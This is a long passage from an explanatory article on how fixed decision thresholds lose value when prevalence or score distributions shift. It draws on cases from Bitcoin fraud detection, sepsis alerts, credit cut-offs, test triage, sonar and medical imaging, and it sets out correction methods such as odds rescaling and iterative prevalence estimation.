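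Bhatt and Sharma conclude that mechanically updating the threshold can't solve the problem at any of these frequencies. But the model was also trained on the recent steps. Refitting the threshold on them repeats the original method with fewer cases, so any error from overfitting remains and the new threshold is noisier. Choosing the threshold on recent transactions that the model had not seen might give a different result. The study doesn't test that, or a correction for the new prevalence.

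### The transactions themselves changed

At step 43, a dark market (an illegal online marketplace) suddenly closed. Weber and colleagues found that every model they tried did poorly afterwards. Even a random forest (another method that combines decision trees) could not reliably detect the new illicit transactions, although they retrained it after every step with the true labels.

Maganti's results show that prevalence can't be the whole explanation. A neural network trained on steps 1 to 34 caught 83% of illicit transactions at step 35, when 13.6% of transactions were illicit. At step 49, a similar 11.8% were illicit, but the network caught only 4% of them. Only 2% of the transactions it flagged at that step were illicit, so a randomly chosen transaction was more likely to be illicit than a flagged one. Moving the threshold does not fix this failure, because the network still ranks the transactions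 in the same order.

Maganti nevertheless calls the change a textbook case of label shift, partly because the overall distribution of features stayed fairly stable. But most transactions are licit, so the illicit ones could change a great deal without affecting that distribution much. Label shift would have left recall at a fixed threshold unchanged, but average recall fell from 54% in steps 35 to 42 to 9% in steps 43 to 49. The threshold with the highest F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.40 between the two periods, although label shift alone would have raised it. Illicit transactions were evidently getting lower scores than before.

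Liang and colleagues found a similar deterioration in Elliptic++, a related dataset that labels Bitcoin addresses instead of transactions. With a split that ignored time, a random forest had an F1 of 0.846. When they tested it only on addresses that first appeared after the training period, F1 fell to 0.257. The illicit share was almost the same in both periods, 5.4% and 5.3%, so a change in prevalence can't have caused the drop. They kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, so a weaker ranking and a badly placed threshold may both have contributed.

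Another flaw in the transaction data is that many features use information from after the transaction. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out what nearly all the features mean. They found that most of the features that supposedly describe a single transaction summarize the history of the addresses involved, up to a date after the whole dataset ends. This contradicts Bhatt and Sharma's statement that every feature uses only information available at the time of the transaction. The same addresses also appear in both early and late steps, so a model can recognize an address instead of detecting suspicious behaviour.

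This leakage probably makes all the study's losses lower than those a real monitoring system would incur. It could either widen or narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

### What survives, and the missing control

The finding that random splits hide deterioration holds despite all these objections. Leakage would tend to make the later tests too easy, but both models still did much worse on them.

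The timing of the excess losses also suggests that they reflect a real change. Bhatt and Sharma report that losses rose sharply at the same steps for logistic regression and XGBoost. Overfitting would be less likely to produce the same peaks in two such different models. Both models faced the same transactions, so chance could explain some of the shared peaks, but it is unlikely to explain an average excess of 132 across a third of the steps when the typical step contains only 950 transactions.

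There is also evidence from a threshold that did not come from training data, in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026). 

The classifier can answer "licit", "illicit" or both. Its threshold comes from a separate calibration period and is set so that the answer includes the true label about 90% of the time. For illicit cases, the answer included the true label 68% of the time in the calibration period, 46% in the period that followed, and 8% after a shutdown. The overall rate rose to 93% because most cases were licit. A decision rule can therefore become much less reliable over time even without overfitting, although these figures don't show how much a new threshold would help.

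The average excess of 69 at a cost ratio of 10 is best read as an upper estimate of what a better threshold could have saved on these data. The share due to drift is unknown, and the share due to prevalence is even more uncertain.

An extended no-shift control would settle much of this. The analyst would hold back some transactions from each ten-step training period and measure the excess in four conditions, using test samples the size of a normal step.

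| Test cases | Threshold chosen on | Sources of excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases, training prevalence | Other held-back cases | Oracle luck and noise in the chosen threshold |
| Held-back cases, training prevalence | Training cases | The same, plus overfitting |
| Held-back cases, resampled to the next step's prevalence | Training cases | The same, plus label shift |
| The next step | Training cases | The same, plus changes in the transactions themselves |

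The difference between each row and the one above it estimates the contribution of one cause. If the second row had an excess near 69 for logistic regression at a cost ratio of 10, drift would explain almost none of the study's result. If that excess were near 20, drift would explain most of the result, and the third row would show how much of drift's contribution was due to prevalence. These estimates are approximate, because the amount the oracle gains by chance also changes with prevalence.

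The held-back cases have to come from the same time steps as the training cases. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) train on the Elliptic data up to step 34, validate on steps 35 to 41 and test on steps 42 onwards. A threshold chosen on their validation steps would avoid overfitting, but it would also be based on more recent data, so either could explain an improvement. The analyst would also need to keep each address on one side of the split. Otherwise the model could recognize addresses among the held-back cases, and the control would understate overfitting.

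## Where a fixed threshold costs most

In the Bitcoin data, the stronger model had the higher ratio of actual loss to best achievable loss. A change in prevalence alone would usually give the stronger model the lower ratio. The explanation depends on which conditions make excess loss large.

Moving a threshold changes the decision only for cases that score between its old and new positions, so all the excess loss comes from those cases. In the worked example, the best threshold rises from 0.95 to 1.79 when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%. Out of 1,000 cases, about 133 negatives and 5 positives score between the two values. Leaving the threshold at 0.95 adds 133 false alarms and avoids misses worth about 54, so the excess loss is 78.

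An operator can use this to bound the excess without labels. If the best threshold is higher than the current one, the excess can't exceed the number of cases between them multiplied by the cost of a false alarm, which is 138 here. If the best threshold is lower, the bound uses the cost of a miss instead.

The excess is therefore large when many cases score near the threshold, when the odds of being positive change by a large factor, and when the model separates the classes weakly, so that the threshold has to move a long way. The quadratic approximation derived earlier contains the same factors. The excess is also proportional to the losses assigned to the two kinds of error, so doubling both losses doubles the excess without moving the best threshold.

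When one kind of error costs far more than the other, few cases may be near the threshold. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) describes two banking tasks, predicting which customers will leave and which loans will default, where the best policy was to intervene with almost everyone. Applying a threshold to an existing model captured roughly 86% to 92% of the available benefit, so the researchers dropped both tasks from their main evaluation. They kept card fraud, where about 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and the model's ranking affects which ones the bank blocks.

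### Weaker and stronger models

Here is the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% for three models whose class averages are 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations apart. The cost ratio is 10, and each model keeps the threshold that was best at 10%.

| Separation | AUC | Old threshold | Best threshold at 2% | Loss per 1,000, old threshold | Best loss | Excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 2.09 | 394 | 190 | 204 | 2.07 |
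| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.79 | 198 | 119 | 78 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 2.03 | 83 | 54 | 29 | 1.53 |

The excess and the ratio are both smaller for better models. The weakest model's threshold has to move three times as far as the strongest model's, through a range that contains many negatives. With the old threshold, the weakest model's loss is nearly twice the 200 from flagging nobody, while the strongest model's loss is well under half of 200.

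This order doesn't hold for every shift. If prevalence falls from 2% to 1%, the excesses are about 5, 6 and 3, so the middle model has the largest. At 2% prevalence the weakest model already flags only about 2% of cases, so raising its threshold can't help much.

The order of the ratios also reverses when the scores move instead of the prevalence. Suppose prevalence stays at 10% and every score drops by 0.5:

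| Separation | Excess per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 56 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 46 | 1.36 |

The ratio now rises with model quality, because the best loss shrinks much faster than the excess. The Bitcoin results look more like this second table, so they fit moving scores, or thresholds chosen on training cases, better than label shift. This evidence is weak because the study compared only two models, and their scores may be far from bell-shaped.

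A team that switches to a better model therefore can't assume that its threshold will need less attention. The better model usually reduces the harm from large changes in prevalence, but it may do little about the harm from a new scanner or a software update.

### Rare events

A rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies the odds of being positive by five, from 1:999 to 1:199. A rise of the same 0.4 percentage points from 10% would multiply them by only 1.04. The best threshold moves as far when prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.5% as when it rises from 10% to about 36%, because both changes multiply the odds by the same amount.

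The excess from keeping an old threshold depends on how serious a miss is. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 10, keeping the threshold tuned for 0.1% prevalence causes an excess of only 5 per 1,000 when prevalence rises to 0.5%. But people often build detectors for rare events because a miss is very serious. With a cost ratio of 100, the excess is 79 per 1,000, about the same as for the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2%. Of every 1,000 cases, 5 are now positive, and the old threshold misses 2.8 of them on average, compared with 1.3 for the best threshold.

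The operator might not notice the change. In that example positives become five times as common, but the share of cases flagged rises only from 1.6% to 1.8%, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Counting confirmed positives doesn't help much in a small sample. A batch of 1,000 cases contains one positive on average before the change and five after, and a batch with two could easily come from either period.

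### One threshold in many places

Prevalence can differ between hospitals, regions and groups of people at the same time, so a shared threshold has the same problem as one kept for years. In the earlier example of seven clinics, the best shared threshold caused an average excess of 101 per 1,000. It produced 168 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 36 at the five clinics with 2% prevalence, and missed 44 ill patients per 1,000 instead of 13 at the two with 30% prevalence.

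Comparing error rates would not reveal this. Under label shift, every clinic has the same false-negative rate and the same false-positive rate at the shared threshold. An auditor who checked only whether those rates were equal across sites or groups would find nothing wrong. (A shared cut-off on probabilities avoids the problem if the probabilities are calibrated at each site.)

Real sites usually differ in more than prevalence. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

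| Health system | Sepsis incidence | Score that catches 60% | False-positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

If only prevalence differed, the same score would catch 60% of cases at every system. The score needed ranged from 14 to 37, so septic patients must have scored differently across systems. One reason may be that each system had fine-tuned the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when it begins before admission, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth.

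According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, and health systems then choose their own. With the four fine-tuned models, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three health systems.

A recommended threshold can also perform poorly because the model itself performs poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the model's first version at its recommended threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments in 2023. That version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a precision of 7.6%. Its AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems above, so a different threshold might not have helped much.

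### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The first version of Epic's model was already running in many hospitals when the pandemic began. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, using a threshold of 6 throughout and at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

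| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have made up 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts per day.

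The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. That was a reasonable response to overloaded staff, but the number of alerts doesn't show that the threshold was too low, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. If more patients had sepsis and nothing else had changed, the best threshold would have fallen, and even more alerts would have been justified. If COVID-19 raised the scores of patients without sepsis, the best threshold would have risen. A shortage of nurses would also have raised it, by making each false alarm more harmful.

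### Credit cut-offs in a downturn

Credit scores are the reverse of the other scores here, because a higher score means a safer borrower. A lender accepts everyone at or above its cut-off, so the cut-off has to rise when defaults become more common.

VantageScore (2014), a company that produces credit scores, gives the example of a lender with a target default rate of 4.5%. In 2005 a cut-off score of 600 met that target. By 2010 the same cut-off gave a default rate of 8.5%, and the lender would have needed a cut-off of 660 to get back to 4.5%. Asset Securitization Report, a trade publication, gives a similar example from the company. A cut-off of 750 gave a default rate of 1% in 2003 and 2.5% in 2009. Restoring the 1% rate would have taken a cut-off of 850.

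These figures don't include losses, but we can estimate the loss at the cut-off if we assume that lending breaks even at a default rate of 4.5%. One default then costs as much as the profit on about 21 good loans. Among 1,000 borrowers at the cut-off with a default rate of 8.5%, 85 defaults cancel the profit on about 1,800 good loans, but only 915 borrowers repay, so the lender loses the profit on nearly 900 good loans by accepting them. The loss per borrower shrinks to zero as scores approach 660, so the total depends on how many borrowers score between 600 and 660.

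The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported VantageScore's finding that between June 2007 and June 2009 the risk of serious delinquency rose by 417% for borrowers in the safest category and by 406% for those in the next, but only about doubled in the "near prime" category. Pure label shift would have multiplied the odds of default by the same factor at every score, so this was not pure label shift. A lender that corrected all its probabilities by one factor would have corrected too little for the safest borrowers or too much for riskier ones.

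Credit scores hardly changed. According to FICO (2010), the company behind the most widely used American credit score, the share of consumers scoring 800 to 850 fell from nearly 19% in April 2008 to just under 18% in April 2010, while the share scoring 500 to 549 rose from about 8% to 9%. A lender that tracked only how many applicants passed its cut-off would have had little warning.

Bhardwaj and Sengupta's evidence suggests that the scores still ranked borrowers reasonably well. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default* (2015), they analysed more than seven million subprime mortgages made between 2000 and 2006, comparing neighbouring score groups by the share of loans that went two years without a payment 90 days late. Among loans made in 2000, that share was 4.5 percentage points higher for borrowers scoring 580 to 619 than for those scoring 540 to 579. Among loans made in 2006, it was only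 1.7 points higher. But lenders had increasingly given riskier terms, such as less documentation or a larger loan relative to the home's value, to borrowers with higher scores. After adjusting for such differences and for economic conditions, they found no decline in the scores' ability to rank borrowers.

A cut-off can also stay high for too long. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lenders' credit score requirements may be stricter than needed* (2014), FICO's Joanne Gaskin cites an internal study of mortgage borrowers with a score of 700. In 2005, about 36 of them paid on time for each one who seriously defaulted, compared with about 91 in 2011. A lender that kept its crisis-era cut-off would have turned away profitable customers. Stricter lending may explain some of the improvement, though, since borrowers who got a mortgage in 2011 had to pass other checks too.

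Asset Securitization Report's *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values* quotes Gaskin's advice to raise cut-offs in downturns and lower them in expansions. FICO had an interest in giving this advice because it was selling a tool for that purpose. The article also describes a fixed threshold that regulators might have imposed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, proposed to define subprime loans partly by credit score when assessing banks. VantageScore's chief executive objected that the risk at a given score changes with the economy.

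Few studies have measured the resulting loss. Przanowski (2014), in *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies*, simulated a bank's portfolio and found that some cut-off strategies that were preferable in good times were worse in a crisis, and vice versa. Peng and Lessmann (2026), in *Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk*, took real mortgage data and artificially raised monthly delinquency from 2.5% to 10%, which more than quadruples the odds. They report AUC, F1 and the accuracy of the probabilities, but not the loss at a fixed cut-off. That loss can't be inferred from their F1 scores. One method scored 0.92 with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance, so its F1 probably reflects mostly the loans that stayed current.

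### Reused thresholds in software testing

When programmers change a large database system, automated tests check the new version. Some failures are "flaky", meaning they disappear if the test runs again, and others need a programmer's attention. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides whether to rerun a failed test automatically. Flaky failures are the positives. A needless rerun costs 1, not rerunning a flaky test costs 8, and every rerun adds 0.15, which gives a threshold of 12.8%.

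Three tests kept that threshold and compared a model's raw probabilities with recalibrated ones. The first two used simulated failures, and the third used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tests differ in size, so only the percentages can be compared between rows.

| Test | Cost, raw probabilities | Cost, recalibrated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later failures | 765.4 | 496.9 | 35% |
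| Different workloads | 1,224.5 | 839.3 | 31% |
| GitHub records | 728.8 | 589.5 | 19% |

The reductions are large, but the one in the first row has little to do with changing prevalence. That test used the last fifth of 3,680 failures, or 736. The cost of 765.4 is exactly what rerunning all of them would cost if 655 were persistent and 81 were flaky, so with raw probabilities every failure was above the threshold and the model made no difference. Sending every failure to a programmer would have cost only 648. The flaky share was 11.0%, close to the 12.6% in the whole dataset. The threshold was correct only for calibrated probabilities, and the raw ones were wrong by about 34 percentage points on average.

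Zhu and colleagues did not calculate an oracle threshold, but their results give a lower limit for the excess. The recalibration in the first row never reverses the order of two scores, so some higher threshold on the raw probabilities would have produced the same decisions. The oracle's cost is therefore at most 496.9, and the excess is at least 268.5, more than a third of the total. The GitHub result is less certain because 89% of the failures had no later run to show whether they were flaky, and the other 11% may not be typical.

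### A sonar threshold that seemed to transfer well

Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, report much less harm from a fixed threshold. Their models detect man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers chose thresholds on images from 16 missions and applied them to 26 missions in other places. The old thresholds produced 1 to 20 more false alarms than an oracle threshold that caught the same share of objects, less than 4% of the total for every model.

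The conditions were favourable because the ratio of clutter to real objects rose only from 99:1 to 155:1, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.6, and the adapted models had AUCs of about 0.99.

But the comparison could hardly have shown a large loss, because two thresholds on the same model that catch the same objects can differ only in the clutter that scores between one object and the next. The 4% figure leaves out the loss from catching too many or too few objects, which is the main risk when a threshold moves to a new place.

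The share of objects caught varied much more, from 77% to 93% across the models, against a benchmark of 85%. One adapted model caught 83% overall, but between 69% and 91% on the three sonar platforms. On the remaining platform it caught about 74%, calculated from the counts, so it fell short of 85% on two of the three. The weakest platform had only 52 objects, so its 69% could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 56% to 80%, which is still below the benchmark.

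A change in the amount of clutter can't explain these differences, so the objects' scores must have differed between surveys. Zimmerman and colleagues compared three types of model and found that the same platform was easiest for all three, so they attribute the differences to the surveys and not to any one model. They recommend calibrating separately for each survey when a contract sets a minimum detection rate.

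## Correcting the threshold after prevalence changes

Calibrating separately for each survey, as the sonar researchers recommend, requires labelled images from every survey. Many operators have less information. They may know only the new prevalence, have new cases without labels, or receive labels months late or only for the cases they flagged. The right correction depends on which of these they have.

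### With a known prevalence

A hospital might learn a disease's new prevalence from a registry or a survey. It can then apply the odds correction described earlier, either to the predictions or to the cut-off.

The new prevalence estimate can be fairly rough. Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 2% in the worked example with two bell curves. If the operator estimates 4%, the score threshold moves to 1.44 instead of the best value, 1.79, and the excess loss is 12 per 1,000 cases. With an estimate of 1%, the excess is 8. Leaving the threshold at 0.95 causes an excess of 78, so correcting it with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two still removes most of the excess loss.

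Rescaling relies on the old probabilities being right, but neural networks are often poorly calibrated even before prevalence changes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) corrects for poor calibration and the new prevalence in one step. The method weights each class in the old labelled images by its new prevalence divided by its old one. After a fall from 10% to 2%, each positive image would count as 0.2 of an image and each negative as 1.09. The method then adjusts the model's raw outputs with a scale factor and a constant for each class, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the weighted data.

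They tested this on 30 public medical imaging tasks, including chest X-rays, colonoscopy and microscopy. For each task they trained a network and set aside 30% of the images to stand in for a new hospital. They removed images from some classes so that the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as common as the rarest. Thresholds tuned on balanced development data did not transfer to the unbalanced sets. *Temperature scaling*, a popular recalibration method, didn't fix the calibration because it divides all of a model's outputs by the same number, which can't shift them towards a particular class. The weighted refit kept the calibration error close to zero even at a ratio of 10 to 1. It reduced the expected cost by 25% on average compared with no recalibration, and by a similar amount when the researchers added random errors to the prevalences.

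The conditions favoured the correction, because removing images at random produces exact label shift and the researchers supplied the new prevalence or a value close to it. Both kinds of error had the same cost, so a 25% lower cost means 25% fewer errors. Some of that improvement probably came from fixing calibration that was already poor before any shift. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

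### With unlabelled cases

If nobody knows the new prevalence, the operator can estimate it from the scores of new cases. The simplest method counts flags. Under label shift both error rates stay fixed, so the share flagged depends only on prevalence, and

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

The hospital's screening model catches 80% of ill patients and flags 5% of healthy ones. If it flags 65 of 1,000 new patients (6.5%), the estimated prevalence is (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. Statisticians call this *inverting the confusion matrix*, after the table that shows how often the model makes each decision for each class. With more than two classes, the formula becomes a set of linear equations.

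The method is unreliable when positives are rare. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 2% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and fewer than 50 flags would give a negative prevalence. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate also distorts the estimate. If the model flags 6% of healthy patients instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate is 3.3% instead of 2%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an iterative method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its flags:

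1. Take the old prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Rescale the odds of every new case from the old prevalence to the current estimate.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities, and use the average as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In symbols, if $p_i$ is the old model's probability for case i, $\pi_0$ is the old prevalence and there are N new cases,

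$$\pi^{(s+1)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_0}\,p_i}{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_0}\,p_i+\frac{1-\pi^{(s)}}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-p_i)}.$$

This is an instance of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way to fit models when some information is missing, here the labels. Each round increases the likelihood of the new data under the current estimate or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the hospital has kept only its flags. At the old prevalence of 10%, a flagged patient had a 64% chance of disease and an unflagged patient had a 2.3% chance. With 65 flagged and 935 unflagged patients, the method proceeds like this:

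| Round | Estimate at the start | Flagged patient | Unflagged patient | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 64.0% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 51.8% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 44.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 38.8% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 25.7% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Limit | 2.0% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The first row shows why averaging the old model's predictions doesn't work. The average is 6.3%, more than three times the true prevalence, because every prediction is still based on the old prevalence of 10%. The table also shows that convergence can be slow. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their main simulation, but stopping after five here would give an estimate of 3.0%.

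Counting flags gives the same 2%, because this model has only two possible outputs. When a model gives a full range of scores, the iterative method uses more information than counting flags does. In the two-bell-curve example, with 1,000 new cases at 2% prevalence, its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for counting flags at the old threshold. In simulations with bell-curve scores, Tasche (2019), *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, also found that counting flags gave the widest intervals, while maximum likelihood, which the iterative method computes, gave some of the narrowest. A more accurate classifier also narrowed the intervals.

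Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with other prevalences, ten times each:

| True prevalence | Iterative estimate | Estimate from flags | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, iterative correction | Accuracy, true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
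| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods gave estimates that were too close to 50%. The flag method's estimates may have been off partly because its error rates came from the training data, where the network probably made fewer mistakes. But even with an estimate of 14.7% when the true prevalence was 10%, the correction gained 3.5 of the possible 3.9 points of accuracy. When prevalence had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

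They also describe a test of whether prevalence has changed, which compares the likelihood of the new data under the old prevalence with their likelihood under the new estimate. The result was significant in all ten runs at every changed prevalence and in none at 50%. At the hospital the test would be decisive, since 65 flags is far from the 125 expected at the old prevalence. But a new scanner that lowered everybody's scores could also produce 65 flags, and the test can't distinguish this from a change in prevalence.

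*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), which also covers 30 medical classification tasks, adds prevalence estimation to this kind of workflow. It reports that prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data, so a hospital without good records could still correct its threshold.

### Why matching the new prevalence isn't enough

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a 0.5% chance of default and half have a 1.5% chance, so the average is 1%. Economists now forecast an average of 5%. The lender could multiply both figures by five, giving 2.5% and 7.5%. It could also assign everybody 5%, or assign the two groups 1% and 9%. All three choices average 5%, but a lender that refuses anyone above 8% would refuse half its borrowers under the third and none under the first two.

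Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows how much this freedom matters by comparing eight ways of adjusting a credit model's probabilities. In his example, the model has 17 possible scores, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the distribution of scores also changes considerably. The AUC in the table is the one the model would have if the adjusted probabilities were correct.

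| Adjustment | Average probability | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (old data) | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| Multiply all probabilities by one factor, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| Standard odds correction | 6.0% | 0.93 |
| Multiply all odds by whatever factor gives 5% | 5.0% | 0.93 |
| Five methods that also aim to keep the old AUC | 4.9% to 5.0% | 0.80 |

The middle three rows imply that the model became much better at ranking borrowers during a recession, which is hard to believe. Tasche therefore suggests requiring the correction to preserve the old AUC as well as match the new prevalence. This is a sensible default for a bank that must not understate its risk, but it assumes that the AUC hasn't changed, which the bank can't check without labels.

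The 6.0% average helps check the correction's assumptions. Under label shift, a higher default rate would also change the mix of scores in a predictable way, and the corrected probabilities would average exactly 5%. When the average differs from a prevalence that the operator trusts, either the change isn't pure label shift or the old probabilities were wrong. This check needs a prevalence from an outside source, because the iterative method's final estimate always equals the average of its own corrected probabilities.

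### Pneumonia: a prevalence-based fix for a score shift

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine image classifiers to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They chose each classifier's threshold by Youden's index on held-out images from the training collection, then applied it to the dataset's official test set of 618 images, 62.5% of which show pneumonia. They also tried setting the threshold so that the share of test images flagged matched an assumed prevalence, which requires no test labels.

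| Threshold | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen on held-out training images | 0.787 |
| Share flagged matched to an assumed prevalence | 0.863 |
| Oracle | 0.870 |

Matching the share flagged closed 92% of the gap to the oracle. A change in prevalence can't have caused that gap, even though the method looks like a correction for prevalence, because label shift changes neither the balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold nor the threshold that maximizes it. Some of the gap could be noise in choosing the thresholds, but most of it must come from changes in the scores.

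The error rates suggest that the scores changed mainly for healthy children, whose images too often scored above the old thresholds. At those thresholds, the classifiers caught 88% to nearly 100% of pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 51% to 67% of healthy children. Vangala and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell test images from training images. Its AUC was 0.90 for healthy children and 0.66 for children with pneumonia, so the healthy images had changed more. The released data don't include enough information to find out why.

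The classifiers raised so many false alarms that they flagged more images than there were pneumonia cases. One of the strongest flagged about 76% of the test set. Reducing the flagged share to near the prevalence raised the threshold, which was the right direction.

Vangala and colleagues don't recommend this as a general rule because it depends on a credible outside estimate of prevalence. It also ignores the relative harm of the two errors. Flagging as many cases as there are positives produces equal numbers of false alarms and misses, which is rarely best when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the worked example at 10% prevalence, before anything changes, switching to this rule would raise the loss from 301 to 427 per 1,000.

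An operator who knows the new prevalence can use the old score distributions to calculate the best threshold and the share of cases it would flag, then flag that share of the new cases, starting from the highest score. In the worked example at 2% prevalence, the share is 4.7%. If every score has also dropped by 0.5, the top 4.7% are still the same cases, so this method corrects for both changes. It fails if only one class's scores have moved, because the old distributions then give the wrong share.

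### A new kind of attack

Estimating prevalence from scores means finding the mixture of old positives and old negatives that would produce the new scores. If a new kind of positive appears, the estimate can be badly wrong.

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested this on a public recording of five days of network traffic. The training data covered Monday to Thursday, when about 13% of connections were attacks. Friday included a wave of port scans, which probe a machine for ways in and were absent from the training data. During that wave 55.5% of connections were attacks, but every estimate of prevalence was 4% or lower. The model scored the scans much like normal traffic, and its AUC fell to 0.56, so the estimators counted most of the scans as normal. An operator who relied on these estimates would have raised the threshold when most connections were attacks.

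Recalibrating on labels from just before the scans, when Friday's attacks were floods of junk traffic, hardly helped. Santillana measured the gap between the share of connections that the model classified as attacks and the true share, averaged over groups of connections with similar confidence. Recalibration reduced this gap from 0.553 to 0.526. A model that flagged nothing would have had a gap of 0.555.

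Retraining on the earlier labels improved the ranking. AUC rose to 0.80 after one pass and 0.84 after two, then fell to 0.76 after four. The gap stayed at 0.554. Recalibrating the retrained model on the scan period's own labels could have reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.12. Retraining had made a good threshold possible, but the earlier labels were not enough to find it.

A small labelled sample would have exposed the problem. Of 50 connections chosen at random during the scans, about 28 would have been attacks, whereas the estimates implied 2 or fewer.

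### With fresh labels

An operator with labels for a random sample of new cases can usually make better use of them by first refitting the model's intercept than by searching for the threshold with the lowest loss. To refit the intercept, the operator adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the corrected probabilities in the sample add up to its number of positives. The operator then applies the usual cost-based threshold to the corrected probabilities.

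When prevalence fell from 10% to 8% in the earlier example, searching for a new threshold on 1,000 labelled cases gave an average excess loss of about 8 per 1,000, compared with 3 for keeping the old threshold. Refitting only the intercept on the same number of cases reduces the excess loss to about 1 per 1,000, because it uses all the cases to estimate a single number and leaves the rest of the old model unchanged.

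Refitting the intercept can also correct some score shifts. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a drop of 0.5 in every score changes all the log-odds by the same amount, so one constant corrects it. If the scores have spread out or narrowed, the operator has to refit a slope as well. Searching for the threshold directly makes more sense if the score distributions have changed shape and labels are plentiful. The labelled cases should be ones the model hasn't trained on. Refitting may have failed on the Bitcoin data partly because it used cases the model had trained on.

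Labels from before the shift are also valuable. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* tests language models that choose between given options without any training on the task. On a hate-speech dataset with artificially shifted prevalences, the iterative correction reduced the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, only from 0.271 to 0.254. Adding recalibration on labelled pre-shift data lowered it to 0.071. Most of the error did not come from the shift, so correcting only for prevalence could not remove it.

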